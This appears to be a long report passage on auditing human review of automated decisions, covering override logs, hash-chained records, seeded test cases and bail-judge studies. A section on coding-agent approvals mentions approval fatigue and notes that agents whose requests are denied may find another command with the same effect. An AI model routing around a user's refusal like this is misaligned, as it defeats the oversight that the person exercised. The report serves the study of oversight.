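A first opinion, recorded before the recommendation appears, helps to show whether the system changed the officer's mind.

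The Florida bill came close to requiring this. It would have required the professional to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI before denying a claim, but it would not have required the insurer to record what the analysis concluded or whether the professional did it before seeing the AI's output. An insurer could have documented every denial as required without any evidence that the analysis was independent.

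Collecting a first opinion on every claim would cancel much of the time that the system saves. Officers who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice. A random 5% of claims would give the benefit office 500 first opinions a year, enough to see how often officers change their minds and in which direction. On these claims, the software has to hold back the recommendation until the officer has entered her view.

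This doesn't work if the reviewer only sees cases that the system has flagged. An employee on Uber's risk team would have known as soon as a file appeared that the software had flagged the driver. The employer would have to mix in some files that the system had not flagged, and accept the extra work of reviewing them.

### Edits that leave the decision alone

Many systems now draft text as well as propose a decision, and reviewers often rewrite the text. Suppose officers change 300 of 1,000 draft letters, 280 only to make the tone kinder and 20 to change the decision. The office's override rate is 30% if it counts every change as an override, but 2% if it counts only changes to the decision.

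CHAP has an optional field called `intent_preserved`, which the reviewer's software sets to "true" if she reworded the decision and "false" if she replaced it. In one example, a junior lawyer approves a contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees, and a partner raises the cap to 24 months because of who the client is, so the field is "false". Shahid and colleagues point out that the two kinds of change call for different fixes. Frequent rewording suggests that the system's decisions are right but badly explained, while frequent replacement suggests that they are wrong.

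The distinction is useful, but the field is only as reliable as the judgment behind it, and CHAP does not define when an edit preserves the original intent. In its own example of preserved intent, a reviewer softens an AI's reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. The entry is marked "true", although a customer would probably regard the offer of money as a new decision.

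A benefit office can avoid most of these disputes by storing the decision separately from the letter. The software then records an override if the result, amount, start date or any condition differs from the recommendation, and an edit if only the letter differs. Officers have to classify a change themselves only when the wording could affect the claimant's rights, for instance when someone deletes the paragraph on how to appeal.

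### Protecting entries from later changes

An organisation under investigation has a motive to alter its records in its own favour. The simplest protection is append-only storage, in which staff can add entries but not edit or delete them. If officer R-0382 had typed the wrong document number, she would add a correction, and both versions would remain.

Somebody with control of the database could still get round this, so a stronger design links the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. The hash of each entry is calculated from its contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

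*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 412 shows that an officer took two seconds over a refusal, and a manager changes this to 12 minutes. The hash of entry 412 no longer matches the hash stored with it. If the manager replaces the stored hash too, entry 413 no longer matches its own stored hash, and so on to the end of the log.

A determined manager could recalculate every later hash, so the office can send the latest hash to an outside body each evening. The manager would then have to change the outside copy as well. CHAP allows for this and for digital signatures by the people who act, so that whoever runs the log cannot invent a decision in a reviewer's name.

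These measures don't guarantee that an entry is true. CHAP's designers state that it offers no defence against a person who approves something without reading it, and a chain of hashes preserves false reasons as well as honest ones. The chain also can't reveal a case that was never logged. The office can check for missing cases by comparing the number of entries with the number of decisions in its payment system.

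A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data when the office no longer needs them. Under CHAP, the office keeps sensitive material in a separate encrypted store and puts only a reference and a hash in the log. It can then delete the claimant's details without breaking the chain. If the hashed data are guessable, such as a date of birth, anyone can try every possible date until one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value before calculating the hash and deleting that value along with the data. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their draft does not yet fully solve the problem of confidentiality.

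### How long to keep an entry

In the housing benefit case, the outcome arrived almost 13 months after the decision, long after the AI Act's six-month minimum had passed.

A better rule is to keep each entry until the deadline for any challenge has passed and the outcome would normally be known, and then allow time for analysis. If a loan's quality can take 24 months to emerge, an extra year for analysis would make the period three years. If someone complains before then, the organisation should keep the entry until the dispute ends, because disputes can last much longer than expected. Uber was fined eight years after the earliest deactivations in dispute.

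Reviewers may have left the firm by the time a regulator examines their decisions. In one of CHAP's scenarios, a regulator examines several years of investment advice, including some by an adviser who no longer works at the firm. Each of her approvals refers to the version of the firm's rules in force at the time. Without that reference, the regulator might judge her advice by rules the firm adopted later.

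Some parts of the entry can be kept for less time than others. After three years, the benefit office could delete the claim number, the documents and the officer's code, and keep only "version 3.2, refusal changed to grant, tax record out of date, later confirmed". The shortened entry would still help the office decide whether to trust the tax data, with much less risk to the claimant and the officer.

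### What recording costs

The best evidence on cost comes from British policing. The Data Protection Act 2018 required forces to log the reason, date and time whenever someone consulted or disclosed personal data in an automated system and, where possible, the person's identity. In the central case of a Home Office estimate published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, staff open records 67.25 million times a year and spend 80 seconds recording each reason, which takes about 1.5 million hours and costs £42.8 million. Police Professional's *New Bill will harness ‘power of data’ to cut bureaucracy* reports that ministers claimed the same saving in hours for dropping the requirement.

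The estimate is rough. It scales up one year of data from four systems at London's Metropolitan Police and ranges from £8.6 million to £142.1 million. Some forces were not recording reasons on all their systems. *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (Home Office, 2023) extended an exemption for older systems to May 2026, partly because some off-the-shelf products had nowhere to enter a reason and the alternative was to write it on paper.

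The government's other argument was that reasons do little for accountability, because an officer who misuses a database will not type the real motive. Parliament removed the requirement for a justification in section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (*Part 5 Data protection and privacy*). The change was in force by June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Statewatch's *UK law changes will make it harder to hold police to account* objects that logs of who opened a record, when and why probably helped investigators identify an officer who was arrested in 2021.

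Statewatch has a point, because a false reason can itself be evidence. If an officer types "burglary inquiry" and there was no burglary, investigators have caught a lie, which they could not have done with a blank field. The government's argument is also weaker for reviewed decisions. Police officers had to explain why they looked at a record, which often only they know. A benefit officer has to explain a decision, and an auditor can check that explanation against the file.

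At the police rates, recording each reason costs about 64p. That is trivial compared with a family's housing benefit, but it would be hard to justify for software that decides which department should receive a letter.

The attention that writing reasons takes away from reviews may matter more than the money it costs. An officer who clears 60 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. Typing a reason every time would take 80 minutes, or almost a fifth of the day. Some of that would come out of the time for reading files, so reviews could get worse even as their documentation improved.

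Regulators have not estimated what these records would cost in other sectors. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that an organisation will spend at least £111 on reading its new guidance, based on three hours and ten minutes of a manager's time. That figure excludes the larger cost of keeping records, which the assessment lists as a continuing cost for companies that use automated decisions but does not estimate. It attributes most such continuing costs to the legislation.

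Keeping these records also reduces privacy, for claimants as well as staff, because each entry creates another copy of facts about a claimant's life. The office need not record every click, since the times the officer opened the file and made the decision are enough for most purposes.

### A minimum for all significant decisions, and more for severe ones

These costs argue for matching the record to what is at stake.

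| Decisions | What to record |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as sending a letter to the right department | System version and weekly totals of recommendations and changes |
| Significant, such as benefits, loans and job applications | All ten fields for every case, with a typed reason for each refusal and override, and first opinions on a random sample |
| Severe or hard to reverse, such as taking a child into care or an arrest after a face match | All of the above, with a first opinion and a typed reason in every case, a separate entry by a second reviewer, and a longer retention period |

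The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer before entering her own.

The possible harm to the claimant is a safer guide to the level of review than the system's confidence. An illustrative policy in CHAP, which organisations are free to change, uses both stakes and confidence. It requires full review of high-stakes tasks. For other tasks, it requires full review if confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if it is below 0.85, and little or no review above that. If the benefit office treated the system's score of 0.81 as confidence and had not marked the claim as high-stakes, the wrongful refusal would have received only a spot check. The score was fairly high because the system had an out-of-date salary, and a reviewer cannot detect errors like that from a confidence score.

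Some decisions move between levels. A first refusal of housing benefit is significant, but a refusal that will lead to eviction next week is severe. The office could let officers raise a case to the higher level, and it should record who lowers a case.

### When a person approves an agent's actions in batches

An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as recommend decisions. Suppose one prepares 200 letters demanding repayment of benefits and asks an officer to approve them together. She spends four minutes reading six of them, then clicks "approve all". A single log entry would make this look like one careful review, while 200 entries might show a named officer approving each letter, which is worse because it suggests that she considered every claimant.

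Each letter needs its own entry, linked to the batch, that shows whether the officer opened it. The other 194 are accurately described as "approved unopened". Approving letters unopened may be acceptable for reminders about a change of office hours, but not for demands that could put people into debt. The entry should also show whether the officer could have removed the letter without rejecting the whole batch, since an all-or-nothing choice discourages her from objecting to a single mistake.

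The reviewer may have relied on the agent's own summary, such as "198 routine, 2 need attention". The office has to keep that summary, because an auditor who finds a mistake among the 198 needs to know that the agent had told the reviewer the case was routine.

The record must also link her approval to what the agent then did. CHAP can attach an approval to the hash of the exact content, so if the agent later changes an amount in a letter, the approval no longer matches it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate recommendation, decision and execution for a similar reason, and call for a new entry each time one agent hands work to another. If a second agent sends the letters and 12 go to old addresses, the office can then see that the officer approved the demands but not the addresses.

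Sometimes an officer approves a rule in advance, for example that the agent may write off debts under £50. The agent might then apply the rule 3,000 times in a month without anyone reviewing the individual debts. Each entry should cite the rule and record that no person reviewed the case. Otherwise the office could count all 3,000 write-offs as human decisions.

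## Whether the records reveal rubber-stamping

A log of every reviewed case shows how often an officer disagrees with the system and how long she takes, but not her catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that she corrects. To estimate that, someone has to recheck real cases or plant cases with known errors among them.

### What a low override rate can prove

Suppose the benefit system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong, and an officer overrides six. She can correct an error only by overriding it, so she caught at most six of the 80, or 7.5%. In general,

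catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

Dividing the 0.6% override rate by the 8% error rate gives the same 7.5%. An auditor can calculate this without judging whether the six overrides were correct. If some of them were mistakes, the true catch rate is lower.

The bound can show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, but it can't rule it out. In the first section, reviewers A and B each faced 80 errors and made 50 overrides, so each could have caught at most 62.5% of the errors. A caught 37.5% and B only 12.5%.

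The same six overrides also mean very different things depending on how often the system is wrong.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Most that six overrides could have caught |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 80 | 7.5% |
| 150 | 4% |

The error rate has to come from an independent recheck, because counting the officer's overrides would give only six errors, all of them caught. Experts should take a random sample of the system's recommendations, including ones the officer accepted, and decide each case from the file without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision.

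A fairly small sample is enough if the override rate is very low. Suppose the experts recheck 200 cases and find 16 wrong recommendations. That is 8%, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the sample) of about 5% to 13%. Even if the true rate were only 5%, the officer could have caught no more than 12% of the errors.

A long run of approvals suggests that an officer has missed errors. If 8% of recommendations are wrong and the errors fall at random, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about 1.5%. An officer who approves 50 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved at least one wrong recommendation, however carefully she read the files.

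The override rate stops being useful once it becomes a target. Suppose the office tells its officers to override at least 5% of cases, and one officer complies by changing the decisions in 50 of her 1,000 cases at random. About four of those 50 will be errors, so she catches about 5% of the 80 errors in her caseload. But the upper bound on the share she could have caught rises from 7.5% to 62.5%, which makes her record look much better.

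### Poland's job centres and Spain's VioGén

The Polish job centres had an override rate but no reliable error rate. According to GISWatch, their software scored each interview answer from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a person's profile. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The digital rights group Panoptykon found that staff changed fewer than one profile in 100.

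If 10% of the profiles were wrong, staff who changed 1% of them caught at most a tenth of the errors. The true error rate may well have been high. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own prior assumptions. These faults are serious, but we can't work out from them how many people got the wrong profile.

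HIIG found that the rules made it difficult to change a profile, so the low override rate reflects the rules as well as the advisers' attention. The system ended after a human rights challenge.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén, the Spanish police tool, to a 2014 study. It describes officers' power to override the tool as a power to raise a score by hand. The 5% of scores that officers overrode should therefore be compared with the share that were too low. If 10% were too low, officers caught at most half of them.

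Nobody has published that share. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), 8% of women whom the system placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. These are not error rates, because a correct score of "low" still allows for some harm, and police protection may have prevented harm in other cases. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores, but the review covered only women who had died, so it can't show how often the system scores living women too low.

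A more useful clue is whether officers raise fewer scores when they are busy. Auditors at Eticas found that officers raised the risk less often when they felt overworked, according to the AI Incident Database. A score's accuracy does not depend on how busy the officer is. If a police force's log showed that officers raised 6% of scores on quiet days and 2% on busy ones, with similar cases on both, officers were probably missing scores that should have been raised on the busy days, or lacked the time to raise them.

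Spain's interior ministry replied that the audit lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007 (AI Incident Database). The sample was small, but the ministry had turned down Eticas's offer to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and free of charge (Eticas, 2024).

Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, gave ABC News a better defence. He said that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust its results, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgments. Their trust could equally mean that they have learnt the tool is usually right or that they have stopped checking its results.

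In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the programme, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that the ministry called it a scheduled update.

### The Home Office tool that asks for reasons only from those who disagree

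The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its staff should consider for particular immigration actions. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

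The first difference makes agreement the quicker option, as it did for the housing benefit officer who had to type a reason only for overrides. The second can distort the log even if every caseworker is careful. Suppose staff can revise a rejection for 30 days but an acceptance for only seven. Evidence that arrives on day ten can then turn a rejection into an acceptance, but not the reverse. The share of acceptances would rise over time even if late evidence favoured each side equally often.

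The Home Office disputes that its staff defer to the tool. In a reply recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it stated that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system.

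The lack of targets is a point in its favour, given how targets affected the Robodebt staff. The separate entry helps only if staff think again at that stage instead of copying the result across. The Home Office also checks a random sample of the data and rules each year. This check could reveal a faulty rule, but not whether caseworkers had noticed the fault.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024 when deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether the reviews worked. In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. It objected to "design nudges" towards acceptance, according to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

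Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the ICO then began to investigate. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still lists IPIC among the immigration tools the government is using or trying out. A rejection rate for each type of recommendation and an independent recheck of a few hundred cases would do more to settle the argument than the wording of the user guides.

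### Time per case and Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reading a file takes time, so a very short review proves that nobody read it. The best-known example is the US health insurer Cigna. A ProPublica investigation, reproduced in a document of the North Dakota Legislature (2025), found that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

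At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took doctors 100 hours in total. The medical director's figure is damaging even without that average. A month of 21 eight-hour days has 604,800 seconds, so she could have spent at most ten seconds on each claim, even if she had done nothing else at work.

Cigna told Becker's that the PxDx tool was a simple way to speed up payments to doctors and that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" it (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, Becker's). In court, Cigna called the ProPublica story "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits misunderstood the process (*Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, InsuranceNewsNet).

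This argument has some merit. PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis" (Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023)), and if a policy really does not cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have little to add. But in that case the doctor is signing off on a fixed rule rather than carrying out a medical review. The plaintiffs complain that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in California allowed a class action over PxDx to proceed (NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025)), although Cigna has won on some points.

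A short review time is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a long one is of careful review. An officer can open a claim, go to lunch and approve it unread an hour later. If she learns that the office flags any review under two minutes, she can leave each file open for slightly longer than that. A short time can also have an innocent explanation. She may have read the paper file before opening the case on screen.

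A sensible pattern of review times is harder to fake. An officer who reads her files will usually spend longer on 40 pages than on two, and longer when the documents conflict. If she spends about 90 seconds on every claim regardless of its length, an auditor has good reason to check some of them, but not yet to accuse her of anything.

### Agreement with colleagues who have not seen the answer

An auditor can compare a reviewer's decisions with a second person's decisions on the same cases. The EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The comparison can reveal rubber-stamping only if the second person decides without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

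Raw agreement between two reviewers is almost worthless when both approve nearly everything. If two officers each override six cases in 1,000 at random, they will still agree 98.8% of the time.

A blind comparison can reveal much more. If an officer accepted 198 of 200 recommendations, for example, two colleagues could decide the same 200 claims from the files alone.

| | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
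| Officer disagreed with the system | 2 |
| Colleague 1 disagreed with the system | 20 |
| Colleague 2 disagreed with the system | 18 |
| The two colleagues disagreed with each other | 16 |
| Both colleagues disagreed with the system | 11 |

The colleagues differed in 16 cases, which shows that some of these claims are matters of judgment, so it would be unfair to treat all 20 of the first colleague's disagreements as errors that the officer missed. But both colleagues rejected the recommendation in 11 cases, and the officer overrode it in at most two of those. The auditor should start with the other nine.

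Colleagues who haven't seen the system's recommendation may still share its mistakes. Ghanem (2026) explains why in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security. Some cases are hard for everyone, so two checks often fail on the same case even if neither checker copied the other. In the housing benefit example, two colleagues who both forgot to open the second folder would have refused the claim and appeared to confirm the system's recommendation.

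Officers can also make the comparison unreliable by discussing the cases with each other. The office can reduce this risk by not announcing which claims it will send for a second opinion.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

The most direct test of rubber-stamping is to give reviewers good and bad recommendations and see whether they respond differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair AI system, advice from a discriminatory one, or no advice. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

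A log of override rates would have looked much the same for both systems. But the experiment doesn't show that reviewers miss every kind of error. Discrimination is often visible only across many cases, whereas anyone who opens the right document in a single file can see that a salary is out of date.

An office can run a smaller test during ordinary work by seeding an officer's queue with a fictional claim. The claim includes a tax record that shows a salary, a letter that shows the job has ended, and a recommendation to refuse. It arrives like any other claim, and if the officer grants it, she has caught the error. The software then removes the claim before anyone makes a payment or sends a letter.

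Suppose an officer catches six of 30 seeded errors. Her detection rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 37%, so she could be missing anywhere from about 63% to 90% of errors. If a colleague catches ten of 30, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. If the officer caught 60 of 300, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 25%.

An officer who clears 60 claims a day, of which one in 100 is a seed, needs 50 working days to collect even 30 results. An office with ten such officers could collect 300 in the same time, which is enough to judge the office as a whole but not to rank its staff.

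The catch rate also needs to be compared with how often the officer overrides in general. An officer who overrides 20% of her cases at random will catch about 20% of the seeds without reading any of them. If she overrides only 0.6% of her ordinary cases but catches 20% of the seeds, she must be noticing something wrong with the seeds.

This officer's figures do not quite fit together, though. Under the bound, someone with her override rate catches at most 7.5% of the system's real errors, if the recheck was right about the 80, yet she caught a larger share of the seeded errors. Chance might explain the gap, since both the recheck and the seeded test used small samples. The seeded errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because people tend to invent errors that others would notice.

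Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio he developed for AI models that check each other's code. The ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by her miss rate on seeded errors. Here it is at least 92.5% ÷ 80%, or about 1.16. A ratio above 1 suggests that the reviewer is weakest where the system is weakest, so the seeded test overstates how well she catches the system's errors. The office can improve the test by copying the seeded errors from real errors that the recheck found.

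Staff may also learn to recognise the seeded cases. If every fictional claimant has a new file and no earlier correspondence, officers will soon notice and tell each other. They have a strong reason to do this if the office uses the results to discipline individuals.

### Airport screening and rare errors

Airports have used seeding, which they call threat image projection, for more than two decades. While a screener examines X-ray images of luggage, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the screener spots it and presses a button, a message explains that the threat was fictional. If the screener misses it, the software reports that too. This gives the airport a record of each screener's hits and misses, and gives screeners immediate feedback, which they almost never get in real work.

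The method also deals with a problem for anyone who reviews an accurate system, which is that people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later research by Wolfe and others found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

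So a test in which half the recommendations are wrong will probably make reviewers look better than they are in daily work, where perhaps one in 100 is wrong. On the experiment's figures, an office might measure a catch rate of 93% in the test when reviewers catch only 70% of errors in daily work. The size of the effect could differ for benefit claims, since the experiment used a visual search, but reviewers who rarely find an error have an obvious reason to stop looking.

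Seeding makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert and so raise the catch rate that the test is meant to measure. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the office seeds errors in another 1%, reviewers see twice as many errors as before. The catch rate may fall again when the seeding stops, so an office that relies on its seeded results should probably keep seeding.

A screener sees so many bags that test results accumulate quickly, and an image of a gun is a threat in any bag. A convincing fake benefit claim takes longer to make, and experts may disagree about the right decision. The office should use only test claims on which experts agree, although this leaves out borderline claims.

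### How often people approve AI agents' requests

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, produce more approval data than any benefit office can. Many of them ask permission before each risky action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests.

We cannot determine from the bound whether users are rubber-stamping requests. They refuse 3% of requests, so if only 1% are dangerous, they could be refusing every dangerous one. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

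A seeded test gave better evidence. Testers blocked a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 chances, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software blog. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%, though it would be wider if a few testers account for many of the trials. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The fall suggests fatigue, since testers who didn't understand the commands would have done badly from the start.

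Anthropic had already described this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its remedy is an automatic classifier that decides which actions may go ahead, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default on several of its plans. The test supports the change, but Anthropic also benefits when agents run longer without stopping, and the 89% figure does not show how many harmless commands the classifier blocked.

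The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That may be right, although people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. The rejections at least show that a 97% approval rate need not mean that users approve whatever the agent proposes.

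Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, but the finding still casts doubt on awareness training as a remedy.

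The approval requests are often part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that file contains. Because these are all reports of damage, they can't show how often approval goes wrong. But in the 31 cases with unclear requests, even a more attentive user might have approved the action.

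Developers also use shortcuts that a log would record as review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is more than rubber-stamping, but it catches only the errors the tests cover, so an auditor would need to know which tests the developer relied on.

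Software that learns from users' approvals should not treat them as clear evidence of trust. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a hundred approvals of one kind of command may reflect habit more than trust. Refusals can also mislead, because agents look for another route when a user denies a request. A log may contain a refusal of one command and, a minute later, an approval of a different command with the same effect. An auditor would be wrong to count that refusal as having stopped the action.

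A log of approval requests also leaves out users' unprompted interventions. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users would seem to have stopped supervising if the log showed only their answers to requests. To capture their supervision, the log also has to record each interruption and what the agent was doing at the time.

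## Whether the records reveal harmful overrides

When a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, an expert who rechecks the file can often find the error. Finding a harmful override is harder, because the auditor has to know that the recommendation would have turned out better. The auditor can know this in the housing benefit case, where the rules and the documents establish whether the woman was entitled. In lending, bail, hiring and child protection, the recommendation rests on a prediction, and the reviewer's decision often prevents anyone from learning whether the prediction was right.

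### One hundred overrides at a bank

Suppose a bank's loan officers override its scoring system 100 times in a year. In 60 cases they lend to someone the system would have refused, and 15 of those borrowers default. In the other 40 they refuse someone the system would have approved. The bank earns £1,200 on a loan that is repaid and loses £8,800 on a default, so it breaks even when 12% of borrowers default.

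Of the 60 approvals, 15 (25%) defaulted. The bank lost £132,000 on those loans and earned £54,000 on the other 45. It would have earned nothing by following the system, so the overrides cost it £78,000 overall. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because 60 borrowers with a true default rate of 12% would produce 15 or more defaults only about 0.4% of the time.

The log holds no outcomes for the 40 refusals, and the verdict on all 100 overrides depends on them.

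| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Effect of the 40 refusals | Effect of all 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£48,000 | −£126,000 |
| 5 | +£2,000 | −£76,000 |
| 13 | +£82,000 | +£4,000 |
| 40 | +£352,000 | +£274,000 |

If at least 13 of the 40 would have defaulted, the officers made the bank money overall. A bank that judges its officers only by recorded losses also gives them a reason to refuse more people, since a wrongful refusal never appears as a loss.

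This is the problem of selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and content moderation. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the core difficulty is that the data available for an evaluation come from the same decision process that people hope to improve.

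The bank could try to estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar records. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this method can produce a single figure under two assumptions. The first is that, among applicants with similar records, refusal is unrelated to whether they would have repaid. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

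The first assumption fails if an officer refused someone because a payslip looked forged but did not write that down. A fuller record of what the officer saw makes this assumption more believable. The second fails if officers refuse, for example, every self-employed applicant under 21, because the bank then has no such borrowers to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even if the record contains everything that mattered.

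### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases

A lenient reviewer's files can sometimes indicate what would have happened to applicants a strict colleague rejected. Suppose the bank randomly gives each of two officers 1,000 applicants whom the system recommended approving. The lenient officer approves 960, of whom 58 default. The strict one approves 900, of whom 52 default. The 60 extra approvals led to six extra defaults, a rate of 10%, so the strict officer seems to have rejected people who were, on balance, worth lending to.

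That conclusion assumes the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. It also leaves out the 40 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. A difference of six defaults between two officers could easily be due to chance, so a reliable comparison needs many more reviewers and cases.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges from a large mid-Atlantic US city. A tool there scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The researchers counted misconduct as missing a court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and they compared the judges with the tool in four steps:

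1. The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants.
2. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and extended the line to 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for the share who would commit misconduct if judges released everybody.
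3. They repeated the exercise for defendants below each cutoff on the risk score, to estimate how the tool would have done at different release rates.
4. They compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who was merely stricter than the tool would not count as less accurate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

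The 69% is rather uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 97%. The estimates also imply that judges detained safer people than they released, but this is uncertain too. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. The detained defendants would therefore have had a rate of about 9% if released, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change that 9% by about six points.

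How often judges overrode the tool did not predict how well they performed. The differences in performance seem to have come from how judges used information that was not part of the tool. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a good predictor of risk. The weaker judges' release rate also fell by 5.6 points in the shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though the later defendants had no connection to that case. An auditor could check a log for both patterns.

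Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, so the method measures more than luck. But the average judge in the study had about 610 cases, and the researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A court could use such results to decide on training or limits on overrides, but disciplining an individual judge over them would be unfair.

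The method fails when managers send the hardest files to the most experienced staff, because differences in outcomes between reviewers then reflect the files each reviewer received. It also needs some reviewers who approve nearly everyone, because otherwise it requires extrapolating the line too far beyond the data.

An office can instead randomise whether officers see the recommendation. Suppose the bank shows its officers the score for 1,000 applicants and hides it for another 1,000. They approve 720 people who repay and 80 who default when they see the score, compared with 700 and 100 when they don't. The bank does not know how many applicants in each group would have repaid, but randomisation makes the numbers about equal. Officers who saw the score therefore turned away about 20 fewer applicants who would have repaid, and made 20 fewer bad loans.

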